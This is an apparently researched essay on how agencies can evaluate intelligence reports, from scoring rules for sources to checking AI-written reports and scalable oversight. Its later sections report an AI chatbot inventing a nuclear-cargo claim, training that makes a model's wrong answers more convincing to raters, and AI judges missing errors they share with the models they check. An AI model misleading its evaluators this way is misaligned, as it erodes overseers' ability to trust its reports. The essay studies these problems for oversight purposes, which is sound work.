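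Training probably helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The second agreement figure comes from only ten reports, and its plausible range runs from below zero to 0.89. Giving some standards more weight than others lowered the correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.61 to 0.51. The experts knew the problems well, but they belonged to the research team that had written the reports, and a correlation with their ratings shows only that the two groups liked similar arguments.

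Marcoci and colleagues left the link between good reasoning and accuracy for a later study. In 2025, Riehle thought that the standards might make accuracy more likely by reducing reasoning errors, but asked how anyone could be sure. He gave the example of an American estimate from October 1990 that correctly predicted Yugoslavia's break-up and would have scored well on most of the standards, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case chosen after the outcome was known.

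Rising grades don't prove that analysts reason better either. Bishop writes that the standards have steadily improved analysis, as measured by the graders who apply them, but the article he cites for this is from 2011. ODNI has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards that list the standards and that analysts can wear on lanyards. Analysts who know what the graders look for may reason better, or they may only have learned to write reports that look better.

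An agency could use reports it has already graded to test whether those with better grades are more accurate. ODNI has graded thousands of reports, and some of their forecasts must be checkable by now. Judges who hadn't seen the grades could score those forecasts for accuracy, and the agency could compare the scores with the grades. It would need to compare forecasts of similar difficulty.

Grading reasoning is still useful. An analyst who has to consider alternatives might have thought of pumps, and a reader who learns that the driver never saw inside the crates can discount his claim. Grading can expose a report that gives no reason to believe it, but a report can earn a good grade even if the driver lied.

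A report's grade also depends on who grades it. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). President Trump's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and internal CIA reviewers agreed that they fell short on tradecraft and political independence. The essay *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* objects that analysts learn from a public retraction to hedge and to avoid judgments that might cause trouble. The CIA published three of the reports, so outsiders can at least apply the standards to them and compare results. But if they disagree about whether a report is impartial, no later event will show who was right, whereas one might settle a disagreement about a forecast.

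### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator can check whether judgments are consistent without knowing the facts or forming an opinion about the judgments' quality. Some sets of judgments can't all be right. For instance, two estimates conflict if they make a shipment more likely within 30 days than within 60.

Suppose an analyst gives the warehouse a 60 per cent chance of holding missile parts, a 30 per cent chance of holding pumps and a 25 per cent chance of holding something else. If it can hold only one of these, the figures should add up to 100 per cent, not 115. Taking 5 points off each would improve her score whatever the crates contain. The score in the table is the sum of the squared errors on the three probabilities, so lower is better.

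| What the crates hold | Error with 60, 30 and 25 per cent | Error with 55, 25 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Missile parts | 0.3125 | 0.3050 |
| Pumps | 0.9125 | 0.9050 |
| Something else | 1.0125 | 1.0050 |

The improvement is certain but tiny, because most of the error comes from not knowing what is in the crates, and arithmetic can't reduce that error.

Estimates in different parts of a report can also contradict each other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that missile parts are present. She gives a shipment within 30 days an 80 per cent chance if they are and a 30 per cent chance if they aren't. The overall chance of a shipment must then be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55 per cent. If she puts it at 70 per cent elsewhere in the report, at least one of her figures is wrong. A reviewer can't tell which one from this check, but can ask her to explain the mismatch.

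Another check is to give an analyst the same evidence twice. An agency might change the names in an old file, wait a few months and ask her for a new judgment. If she put the probability of missile parts at 40 per cent the first time and 70 per cent the second, at least one answer must be 15 or more points away from the probability the evidence supports. The agency can also compare the judgments of two analysts who have seen the same evidence but haven't spoken to each other. Or it can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colonel's nationality, and see whether the judgment changes.

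A contradiction is good evidence that something is wrong, but passing these checks is only weak evidence that a report is right, because they miss any error that an analyst makes consistently. Someone who believes that every guarded warehouse holds missiles will give the same answer every time, and her probabilities may add up. An analyst who knows about the checks can also pass them by correcting her arithmetic or looking up her previous answer. Too much consistency from a human source can even be suspicious, because a liar may have rehearsed his story, while an honest driver may remember the crates a little differently each time he describes them.

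### Paying sources to be honest

An agency that can never check a source's answer could pay two sources whenever their answers match, but this can make honesty unprofitable. Suppose that 10 warehouses in 100 hold missile parts, and that the driver and the packer are each right 80 per cent of the time. A driver who thinks he has seen missile parts should expect the packer to report them only 38 per cent of the time, so he is more likely to be paid if he says he saw none.

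In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a better rule, called peer prediction. The agency uses the driver's report to calculate how likely the packer is to report missile parts. It then pays the driver according to how good that forecast turns out to be, rather than for matching the packer.

In the original warehouse example, the probability of missile parts was 20 per cent before anyone reported. If the driver reports missile parts, the agency calculates a 50 per cent chance that the packer will too. If the driver reports none, the chance that the packer will report them is about 24 per cent. The agency scores this forecast against the packer's actual answer and pays the driver 1 minus the Brier score.

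| What the driver thinks he saw | Average payment if he is honest | Average payment if he lies |
|---|---|---|
| Missile parts | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| No missile parts | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The driver does best by reporting honestly, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. An honest report leads the agency to the same forecast the driver would make himself, and a lie leads it to a worse one.

This requires a lot of assumptions. The agency must know how common missile parts are and how often each source is right, and the sources must hold the same beliefs about both. Their errors must be independent, and the payment must matter more to them than anything Colonel Tarn might offer. The driver must also expect the packer to be honest. Miller and his colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that no source can gain by lying if the others tell the truth. But there are other equilibria.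 If both men always deny seeing missile parts, each earns 0.94 per warehouse, compared with an average of 0.80 for honesty, and the agency learns nothing.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need for the agency to know the probabilities. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts:

Score = ln(x ÷ y) + α × Σ xₖ × ln(pₖ ÷ xₖ)

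In the first part, x is the share of the group that gave the person's answer, and y is the geometric mean of the shares the group predicted for it. The natural logarithm, ln, is positive when the answer is more common than people predicted. The second part compares the person's predicted share, pₖ, with the actual share, xₖ, for every possible answer k, and is at most zero. α sets how much the predictions count.

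Suppose ten analysts say whether they think the warehouse holds missile parts. Four say yes and predict that 40 per cent of the group will say yes. Six say no and predict that 20 per cent will say yes. With α = 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Analysts who said yes | Analysts who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share giving this answer | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Average predicted share | 26 per cent | 71 per cent |
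| Score for the answer | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Score for the prediction | 0 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.42 | −0.28 |

The minority gets the better score because "yes" was more common than the group expected. The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes there are missile parts should expect more believers than a doubter would, so she should also expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. She therefore expects to score best by giving her real opinion.

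Prelec's proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Agencies seldom have many people with separate information about one warehouse, so the method suits a panel of graders better than a handful of sources. Members can still collude, because the scores always average zero when α = 1, and a group that agrees in advance to answer "no" does as well on average as an honest one.

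Analysts can answer honestly and still be wrong. Suppose that Colonel Tarn's dummy missiles fool nine analysts out of ten, and that all ten had predicted that 70 per cent of the group would say the missiles were real. The nine who were fooled each score 0.13, and the one who recognised the dummies scores −1.21. She was honest and right, but she scored badly because her answer was less common than the group had predicted. The name "truth serum" is fair in that the method encourages people to say what they believe. If it had worked perfectly on Curveball's American supporters, it would have shown only that they sincerely believed him.

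### Checking a random sample

If a check is possible but expensive, an agency can check a random sample of claims and use the result to limit the likely error rate for the rest. Suppose a source's error rate is p. The chance that n randomly chosen claims all turn out to be true is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a clean sample:

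(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Checks without an error | Upper bound from 3 ÷ n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |

After 60 checks that find no errors, the source could still be wrong up to about 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this a 95 per cent bound because a source with a higher error rate would pass all 60 checks less than 5 per cent of the time. One error in the 60 would raise the bound to about 8 per cent. These figures assume that the checks are right. If an inspector misses one false claim in five, the bound after 60 clean checks rises from about 5 to about 6 per cent.

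The sample must be random because any other method tends to favour some claims. Inspectors prefer warehouses that are easy to reach, and a source may steer them towards claims he knows are true. If he can guess which claims the agency will check, he can be careful with those and invent the rest. The agency should therefore draw the sample after he has reported and not let him know how it chooses.

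A random sample covers only the kinds of claim in the pool it was drawn from, roughly in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose the driver makes 1,000 claims, 900 about trucks and 100 about cargo. A sample of 60 will contain about six cargo claims. If all 60 are true, the agency can be fairly confident that no more than about 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. But all 50 could be about cargo, which would make him wrong half the time on the subject that matters most. To rule out a 5 per cent error rate for cargo, the agency would have to check about 45 of the 100 cargo claims and find no errors, or nearly 60 if he had made thousands of cargo claims.

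The bound also doesn't apply to next year's claims if the driver has since lost his access or is being paid by someone new. And 60 claims from one visit to a warehouse don't count as 60 separate checks, because one mistake about which building he was in could make them all false.

Sixty searches might cost more than the driver is worth, but the agency can also use them to test its cheaper methods. It can grade the reasoning in each report and run the consistency checks before the search, then see whether the reports that did well were right more often. This would show whether a good grade is evidence of accuracy for reports of that kind, which ODNI's grades alone can't show.

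## Checking reports written by AI systems

An AI system can write a report that appears to meet an agency's standards even when the evidence behind it is weak. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report written with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN revealed this in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

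### The ship's cargo

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the incident as CNN's unnamed sources described it. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

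The first use of AI produced a false claim, and the second made it hard to see where the claim had come from. According to Ynetnews, readers were used to treating the format as reliable. They probably assumed that a person or an intercept had identified the cargo.

The check that finally stopped the operation could have happened before the report went out. Someone other than the analyst could have opened the manifest and the intercepts and looked for any statement that the cargo was nuclear. If there was none, the report should have presented the claim as an inference made by software. American directives on sourcing and analytic standards already require analysts to cite their sources and to separate information from judgment.

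It's hard to say how much this check would have found. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what the chatbot misidentified, or which verification procedures the military applied before the report reached the boarding force. If the manifest listed a pump that a nuclear plant could use, the reviewer would have found a weak inference rather than an invention, which would still have been a good reason to keep the aircraft on the ground.

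A reader who could not see the sources could still have considered the base rate. If one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, a chatbot that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will raise about ten false alarms for every ship that carries them.

The evidence for the story is limited. CNN had four sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false", and it could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other accounts all repeat CNN, so they don't corroborate it. The same is true of a letter in which three senators asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish the failures.

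Standards cannot keep every AI-generated error out of intelligence products, just as they cannot ensure that human sources never lie. The senators wrote that strong standards should exclude all such errors, but a more realistic aim would be for every agency to check AI-written claims in the same way and record how many prove false. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and have no common standards for verifying what the tools produce.

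Telling analysts to check AI output may not be enough. Veteran officials cited by Ynetnews said that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school that found that people who use chatbots spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. An agency could measure this problem by planting false claims in draft reports and counting how many its reviewers catch.

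### The CIA's AI-generated report

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the report was written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. None of the three articles identifies the report's subject or who checked it. "Without human involvement" could mean that nobody edited the text or, much more worrying for an evaluator, that nobody compared it with the evidence before it went out.

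Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but not to do analysts' thinking for them. Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because they are where an analyst decides what the evidence means. Using similar software to write a draft and to check it against the standards is also risky, because the software could come to add whatever helps a draft pass the check, such as a paragraph on alternatives, without improving the argument.

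According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ellis also said that analysts were already experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. In the article's account, he raised four questions: how to source and validate analysis done with AI, how much confidence to attach to it, how to distinguish it from human judgment, and what standards should govern its use in finished intelligence.

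The existing rule for relayed claims, which is to cite the most original source, suggests that the report on the ship should have cited the manifest and each intercept. The source descriptor should have named the chatbot as the tool that drew the conclusion and given its version, the date and the analyst's question. A reviewer could then have repeated the query and seen whether the answer changed.

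### Checking claims with software

Human judges can split a report into single claims and check each one, but this takes too long for thousands of AI-written pages. Researchers have therefore automated it. FActScore, which Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, tested biographies written by large language models, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots. It works in four steps:

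1. A language model splits the biography into short statements containing one fact each.
2. Software retrieves passages about the person from Wikipedia.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support each statement.
4. The score is the share of statements that they support.

Human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58 per cent, and the automated scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. This agreement supports using automated scores to compare models, but it is weaker evidence that the checker judges any single claim correctly, because a checker that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the right total.

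SAFE, published in 2024 by Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It splits the text into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it runs several searches, using the results of each search to choose the next, and then labels the claim as supported or not.

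SAFE agreed with human raters on 72 per cent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and thought SAFE was right in 76. If SAFE was also right whenever it agreed with the humans, its overall accuracy was 72 + 0.28 × 76, or about 93 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because software and people can both accept the same misleading web page.

FActScore measures only precision, so Wei and colleagues added a rough measure of recall. They choose a number K of facts that a reader would want, and count how many supported claims the answer contains, up to K:

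Recall = supported claims ÷ K (at most 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the invented warehouse report has five decided claims, four of them supported, and K is 8. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its score is about 0.62. The trivial claim about the river counts towards K like any other, unless the software removes it as irrelevant.

More recent checkers can read the sources that a report cites. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a long report, in this case giving investment advice on large American companies. One model, GPT-5, extracted the claims and citations. Another, GPT-4.1, compared each claim with the text of the cited page, and a third searched the web for any page the software could not open. The researchers also separated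 numerical claims, such as a company's revenue, from descriptive ones, such as a change in its policy. This is sensible because a model may be much better at checking one kind than the other.

Researchers have hardly tested automated checking on intelligence reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in work with public information. More than 20 raised concerns about hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. Only one measured how often this happened in a complete system. The rate was 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. The survey also found that evaluators had tested systems that choose their own tools, but never against attempts to deceive them, which is a serious omission for intelligence.

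If a web search finds nothing about the contents of a guarded warehouse, SAFE will label a claim that it holds missile parts "not supported", whether the claim is true or false. For claims about secret subjects, the checker needs access to the agency's own files and a separate label for "no evidence either way". Even then, it can only establish whether the files support a claim.

### Checking citations

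In 2021 Hannah Rashkin, Vitaly Nikolaev and colleagues at Google proposed a standard for this narrower question, called "attributable to identified sources". A rater first decides whether a statement is clear enough to understand in its context. "He runs it" fails if nobody can tell who "he" is or what "it" is. The rater then decides whether a reader of the source would accept the statement with "According to this source" added before it. By design, the standard does not test whether the source is right.

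Many of an analyst's claims need more than one source. The ALCE benchmark, which Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, allows for this by having a model check whether all the passages cited for a statement, taken together, support it. If they do, the statement gets full marks for citation recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations would still support the statement without it.

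In the earlier K7 example, the claim that the warehouse holds missile guidance units needed support from both the driver's report and the packing list. We can extend the example with a barman who repeats what the driver said about the stamp.

| Sources cited for the claim | Supported? | Relevant citations |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | No | 0 of 1 |
| Driver and packing list | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Driver, barman and packing list | Yes | 1 of 3 |

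The last row shows a flaw in the rule. The evaluator can remove either the driver or the barman without losing support for the claim, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant, although the claim needs one of them. The rule also gives no way to identify which man was the original source. On one of ALCE's three sets of questions, statements by even the best models in 2023 lacked full support about half the time.

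Later systems did better on some tasks but still made many mistakes. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues reported in Nature Communications in 2025 that when GPT-4o answered medical questions using web search, about 30 per cent of its statements were not supported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. DeepTRACE, a 2025 audit by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found that between 40 and 80 per cent of citations were accurate, depending on the AI system. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are more useful for knowing what errors to look for than for estimating how often they occur now.

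A long report can contain an unsupported claim even when most of its citations are good. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

These error rates may overstate the errors in claims that combine sources. In the medical study, a statement counted as supported if at least one cited page supported it, and Haque's checker also compares claims with one page at a time. Either method would reject the K7 claim, since neither the driver's report nor the packing list supports it alone. A model that usefully connects two documents could therefore score worse than one that copies a sentence from each. Evaluators should check each claim against its sources both separately and together, and have a person read the claims that pass only when the sources are combined.

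Automated judges don't always agree with people about whether a source supports a claim. Nandan Thakur, Ronak Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of full, partial or no support with those of human assessors in an evaluation run by TREC, an American programme for testing search systems. Their ratings matched 56 per cent of the time when the humans worked from scratch, and 72 per cent when they started from the model's ratings and corrected them. The increase could mean that the model's ratings helped people notice things they would otherwise have missed, or that people were too willing to accept them.

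A claim's support and its truth need separate verdicts. Suppose inspectors have found pumps in the guarded warehouse, and an AI-written report makes one of these claims:

| Claim and citation | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, citing a photograph that shows them | Yes | Yes |
| Missile parts, citing the driver who reported them | Yes | No |
| Guards, citing a list of port fees | No | Yes |
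| Missile parts, citing an invoice for pumps | No | No |

Haque and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it does not appear in the cited sources, so the third claim would raise a report's hallucination rate even though it is true, while the second claim would not raise it. The senators' letter includes a possible real case like the second claim. It cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data for an American strike on Minab, in Iran. If those reports are correct, the platform's output may have matched its data and still been wrong about what was on the ground.

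### Judging whether AI-written reports are useful

A report can pass all these checks and still not help anyone. The survey by Palmieri and colleagues found many studies on collecting and analysing public information, but few on verifying it, reporting it or using it to make decisions. It also describes two tests of models on cybersecurity. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o got 91 per cent right, while human experts averaged 72 per cent. But the other test required models to sort through raw material, investigate it and write a report, as security analysts do, and no model described complex attackers or wrote reports well enough for analysts to accept.

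Asking experienced readers to rate every report is slow, so some researchers have tried to reproduce their ratings with software. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, studied the reports that analysts write about security alerts to tell managers whether an attack is under way and what to do about it. They drew up a checklist from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, then had a language model apply it from several points of view. They report that the model's ratings were closer to veterans' ratings than those of earlier automated methods, and that its comments were more useful for improving reports.

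The checklist covers several things that affect a decision, such as how specific the recommended actions are and whether the report suits its reader. But agreement with veterans shows only that the software gives high ratings to the same reports they do. One criterion is how clear and persuasive the main conclusion is, and the report on the Chinese ship was evidently persuasive. A better test would be whether managers who received the highly rated reports dealt with attacks faster or ignored more false alarms.

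Investment research allows a test of this kind because companies publish their results and share prices move. Haque and colleagues collected 100 professional reports from two firms, covering 25 companies and two quarters of 2025, and had four AI agents write matching reports. To find a judge of quality, they first had eight experts rate a sample of 32 AI-written reports, spending tens of hours on each. GPT-5's ratings matched the experts' in 80 per cent of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 53.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's in 31.2 per cent.

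The researchers chose GPT-5 as the judge. Its 80 per cent is probably slightly too high, because they picked the best of three models on the same small sample that produced the figure. The gap between the models is still large enough to show that an evaluator can't assume any capable model will judge as experts do.

The next table compares the agents with one of the firms. Quality runs from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Forecast error is the percentage error in predictions of figures such as revenue and profit. The last column shows how often a share price had moved in the direction of a "buy" or "sell" recommendation after six months.

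| Author | Quality | Forecast error | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional firm | 2.84 | 17.1 per cent | 53.3 per cent |
| Gemini | 2.31 | 23.1 per cent | 61.9 per cent |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6 per cent | 71.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5 per cent | 76.9 per cent |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5 per cent | 61.8 per cent |

The firm's reports had the best quality scores and the lowest overall forecast error, but its recommendations were right least often. Among the agents, the two with the best quality scores made the worst forecasts. Five authors are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to judge a report's accuracy by its quality score.

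The firm's lead over Grok in the forecasting column depends on how the researchers combined six kinds of forecast. A plain average of the six errors puts Grok ahead, with 17.1 per cent to the firm's 18.3, because the firm was very bad at predicting free cash flow. The recommendation scores also need to be compared with a base rate, because an agent that always recommended buying would do well whenever most shares rose.

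Most analysts will use AI to help with their own reports. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), Jian Xue, Qian Zhang and Wu Zhu studied financial analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it used 40 per cent more distinct sources in their reports, covered 34 per cent more topics and published sooner, but their forecast errors rose by 59 per cent. The researchers think these analysts received a more balanced mix of good and bad news, which they found harder to turn into a single forecast, especially when they were busy.

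A reviewer using a checklist that gives credit for wide sourcing and full coverage would have rated these reports as an improvement. They may have been better for readers who wanted background, but not for those who relied on the forecasts. The study covers an early AI product in one industry, so intelligence analysts with newer tools might do better. An agency could test this by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of its analysts and comparing the accuracy of the two groups' forecasts on the same questions.

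### Grading a model that keeps changing

The Admiralty code assigns a letter for a source's reliability based on the source's record. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that the ability to build and test a human source's reliability over time will matter more as AI makes fabrication easier. A model's record is harder to use because the developer may replace the model, sometimes without changing its name.

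An AI model's reliability can change greatly between versions. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked GPT-4 in March and June of 2023 whether various numbers were prime. It answered 84 per cent correctly in March and 51 per cent in June. An agency that had graded the March version would have had the wrong reliability grade on file by June. Analysts can also change a model's reliability by wording a question differently or connecting the model to a new database.

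A letter grade for "the chatbot" is therefore nearly useless, but an agency can grade a particular version, with fixed settings and data, on a particular kind of claim. This is easier than grading a person in one respect, because a model can answer 300 test questions in an afternoon, while the driver may make ten checkable claims in a year. If the model gets all 300 right, the agency can be fairly confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1 per cent. The agency can repeat the test whenever the version changes, and should grade the new version F ("cannot be judged") until it has.

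The test questions have to resemble the real ones, and the answers can't be on the web or in the data the model learned from. Old cases from the agency's own files, with the names and dates changed, would be a good choice.

### Why agreement between models is weak corroboration

If an analyst had asked a second chatbot about the ship's cargo, the answer might not have been an independent check, because both chatbots may have used the same web pages, been trained on the same data or even run on the same underlying model. A former official quoted by Hindustan Times said the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones.

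Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much more than 350 models share mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four possible answers, so two models choosing wrong ones at random would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

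Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64 per cent of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is 98 per cent likely to be right. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong too, and that they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. They are then both right 72 per cent of the time and give the same wrong answer 7.2 per cent of the time, so an answer they agree on is only 91 per cent likely to be right. This is still better than the 80 per cent for one model alone, but the chance of error is more than four times what an analyst would calculate by assuming independence.

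Shared errors also affect AI judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models used as judges favour other models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A model that checks a report may therefore miss the errors that the model that wrote it is most likely to make. Before relying on a pair of models, an agency should give both of them questions with known answers and count the mistakes they share. For an important claim, asking a person to open the manifest is better than asking a third model.

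### Credit for an enzyme system

Disputes over credit can arise even when a claim is true. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

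Both statements could be true, because "helped" doesn't specify how much Claude added. Whether the system works as described is a separate question that other laboratories can settle by experiment. But if Claude's conclusions relied on the group's findings, its agreement does not corroborate them, any more than the barman's agreement corroborates the driver.

To divide the credit, an evaluator would need dated records of what the researchers gave Claude and what it produced, and some idea of what each could have achieved alone. Suppose the full discovery is worth 10, the researchers' work would have been worth 6 without Claude, and Claude would have found nothing without their work. The Shapley value then gives the researchers 8 and Claude 2. If the researchers had already found everything of importance, Claude's share would be zero.

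The evaluator could estimate Claude's contribution by running the same version again without the group's findings. The rerun would need to be cut off from the web, because the model could look up the findings once they were public. A failed rerun would show that Claude's result had depended on the group's work, but not that the group had already understood what was in Claude's output. To establish that, the evaluator would need the group's notes from before they used Claude.

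## AI answers that the evaluator cannot check directly

The checks on an AI-written report work when someone can open the manifest or read the cited page, but not when the answer depends on knowledge or reasoning that the evaluator lacks, as with a 500-page proof or a pattern spread across a million intercepts. Researchers call supervising AI on such tasks "scalable oversight". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that require it.

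An evaluator who cannot check answers directly may reward answers that only look right. Suppose an evaluator judges two versions of a model on 100 questions and approves 90 per cent of the correct answers from each. Version A answers 70 questions correctly, and the evaluator approves 20 per cent of its wrong answers, so it gets 63 + 6 = 69 approvals. Version B answers only 60 correctly, but the evaluator approves 60 per cent of its wrong answers, so it gets 54 + 24 = 78. A developer who chose the version with more approvals would choose B, even though it is less accurate.

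Developers train most chatbots partly on people's ratings, which can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers a model gave before and after this kind of training. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

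### A source with unique access

An agency that relies on a model's analysis of a million intercepts is in much the same position as it was with the driver's claim about the crates. It can judge the analysis only by its content and by the model's record on other, perhaps easier, claims.

But the agency can test a model in ways that it can't test a driver. It can give the model thousands of test questions. It can also put the same question to a fresh copy that has no record of the first conversation, whereas the driver would notice that the agency kept asking about the same crates. And it can return to an earlier point in a conversation and ask something else.

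Copies of a model, however, are not independent sources. If a model has wrongly learned that the stamp K7 marks a missile part, 1,000 copies will probably all make the same mistake, and the evaluator can find it only by asking questions with known answers.

### Seeded questions for weaker judges

Seeded questions can test the judge as well as the source. Experts choose questions and withhold the answers. People who know less then try to answer with the model's help, and researchers check their answers against the experts' to see how often they succeed. Researchers call this design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the laypeople's and the experts' (*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models*, 2024).

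In an early experiment, described in Bowman and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), participants chatted with an unreliable model about hard academic questions and about texts they had too little time to read. They did better than either the model alone or they themselves did without it. Beating the model matters because participants could have matched it by simply copying its answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that later studies of people working with AI found that the benefits depended heavily on the task.

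An agency that ran such a test would want to know how many of the answers its judges accept are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 seeded questions correctly, and the judge accepts 76 of the correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. About 10 per cent of the 84 accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all the model's answers. Using the judge roughly halves the error rate but also rejects four correct answers. These figures apply to the agency's real questions only if the model and the judge make mistakes on them at about the same rates as on the seeded ones.

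Seeded questions now include research problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge whose creators had already solved them. Some had been open for years. Marking is still hard with a solution in hand, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an attempt is correct without expert review.

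### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may only have to settle a dispute over one quotation or one step in an argument. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In experiments with human consultants, the consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

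Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Each question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 48 per cent | 76 per cent |
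| People | 60 per cent | 88 per cent |

This is good evidence that debate helps a judge who lacks a document, but a judge who can't follow the reasoning has a different problem. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied both situations, using weaker models as judges. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every kind of task. Judgments were also more accurate with debate than when the judge answered alone if the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of this comparison were mixed when everyone had the same information, as in mathematics.

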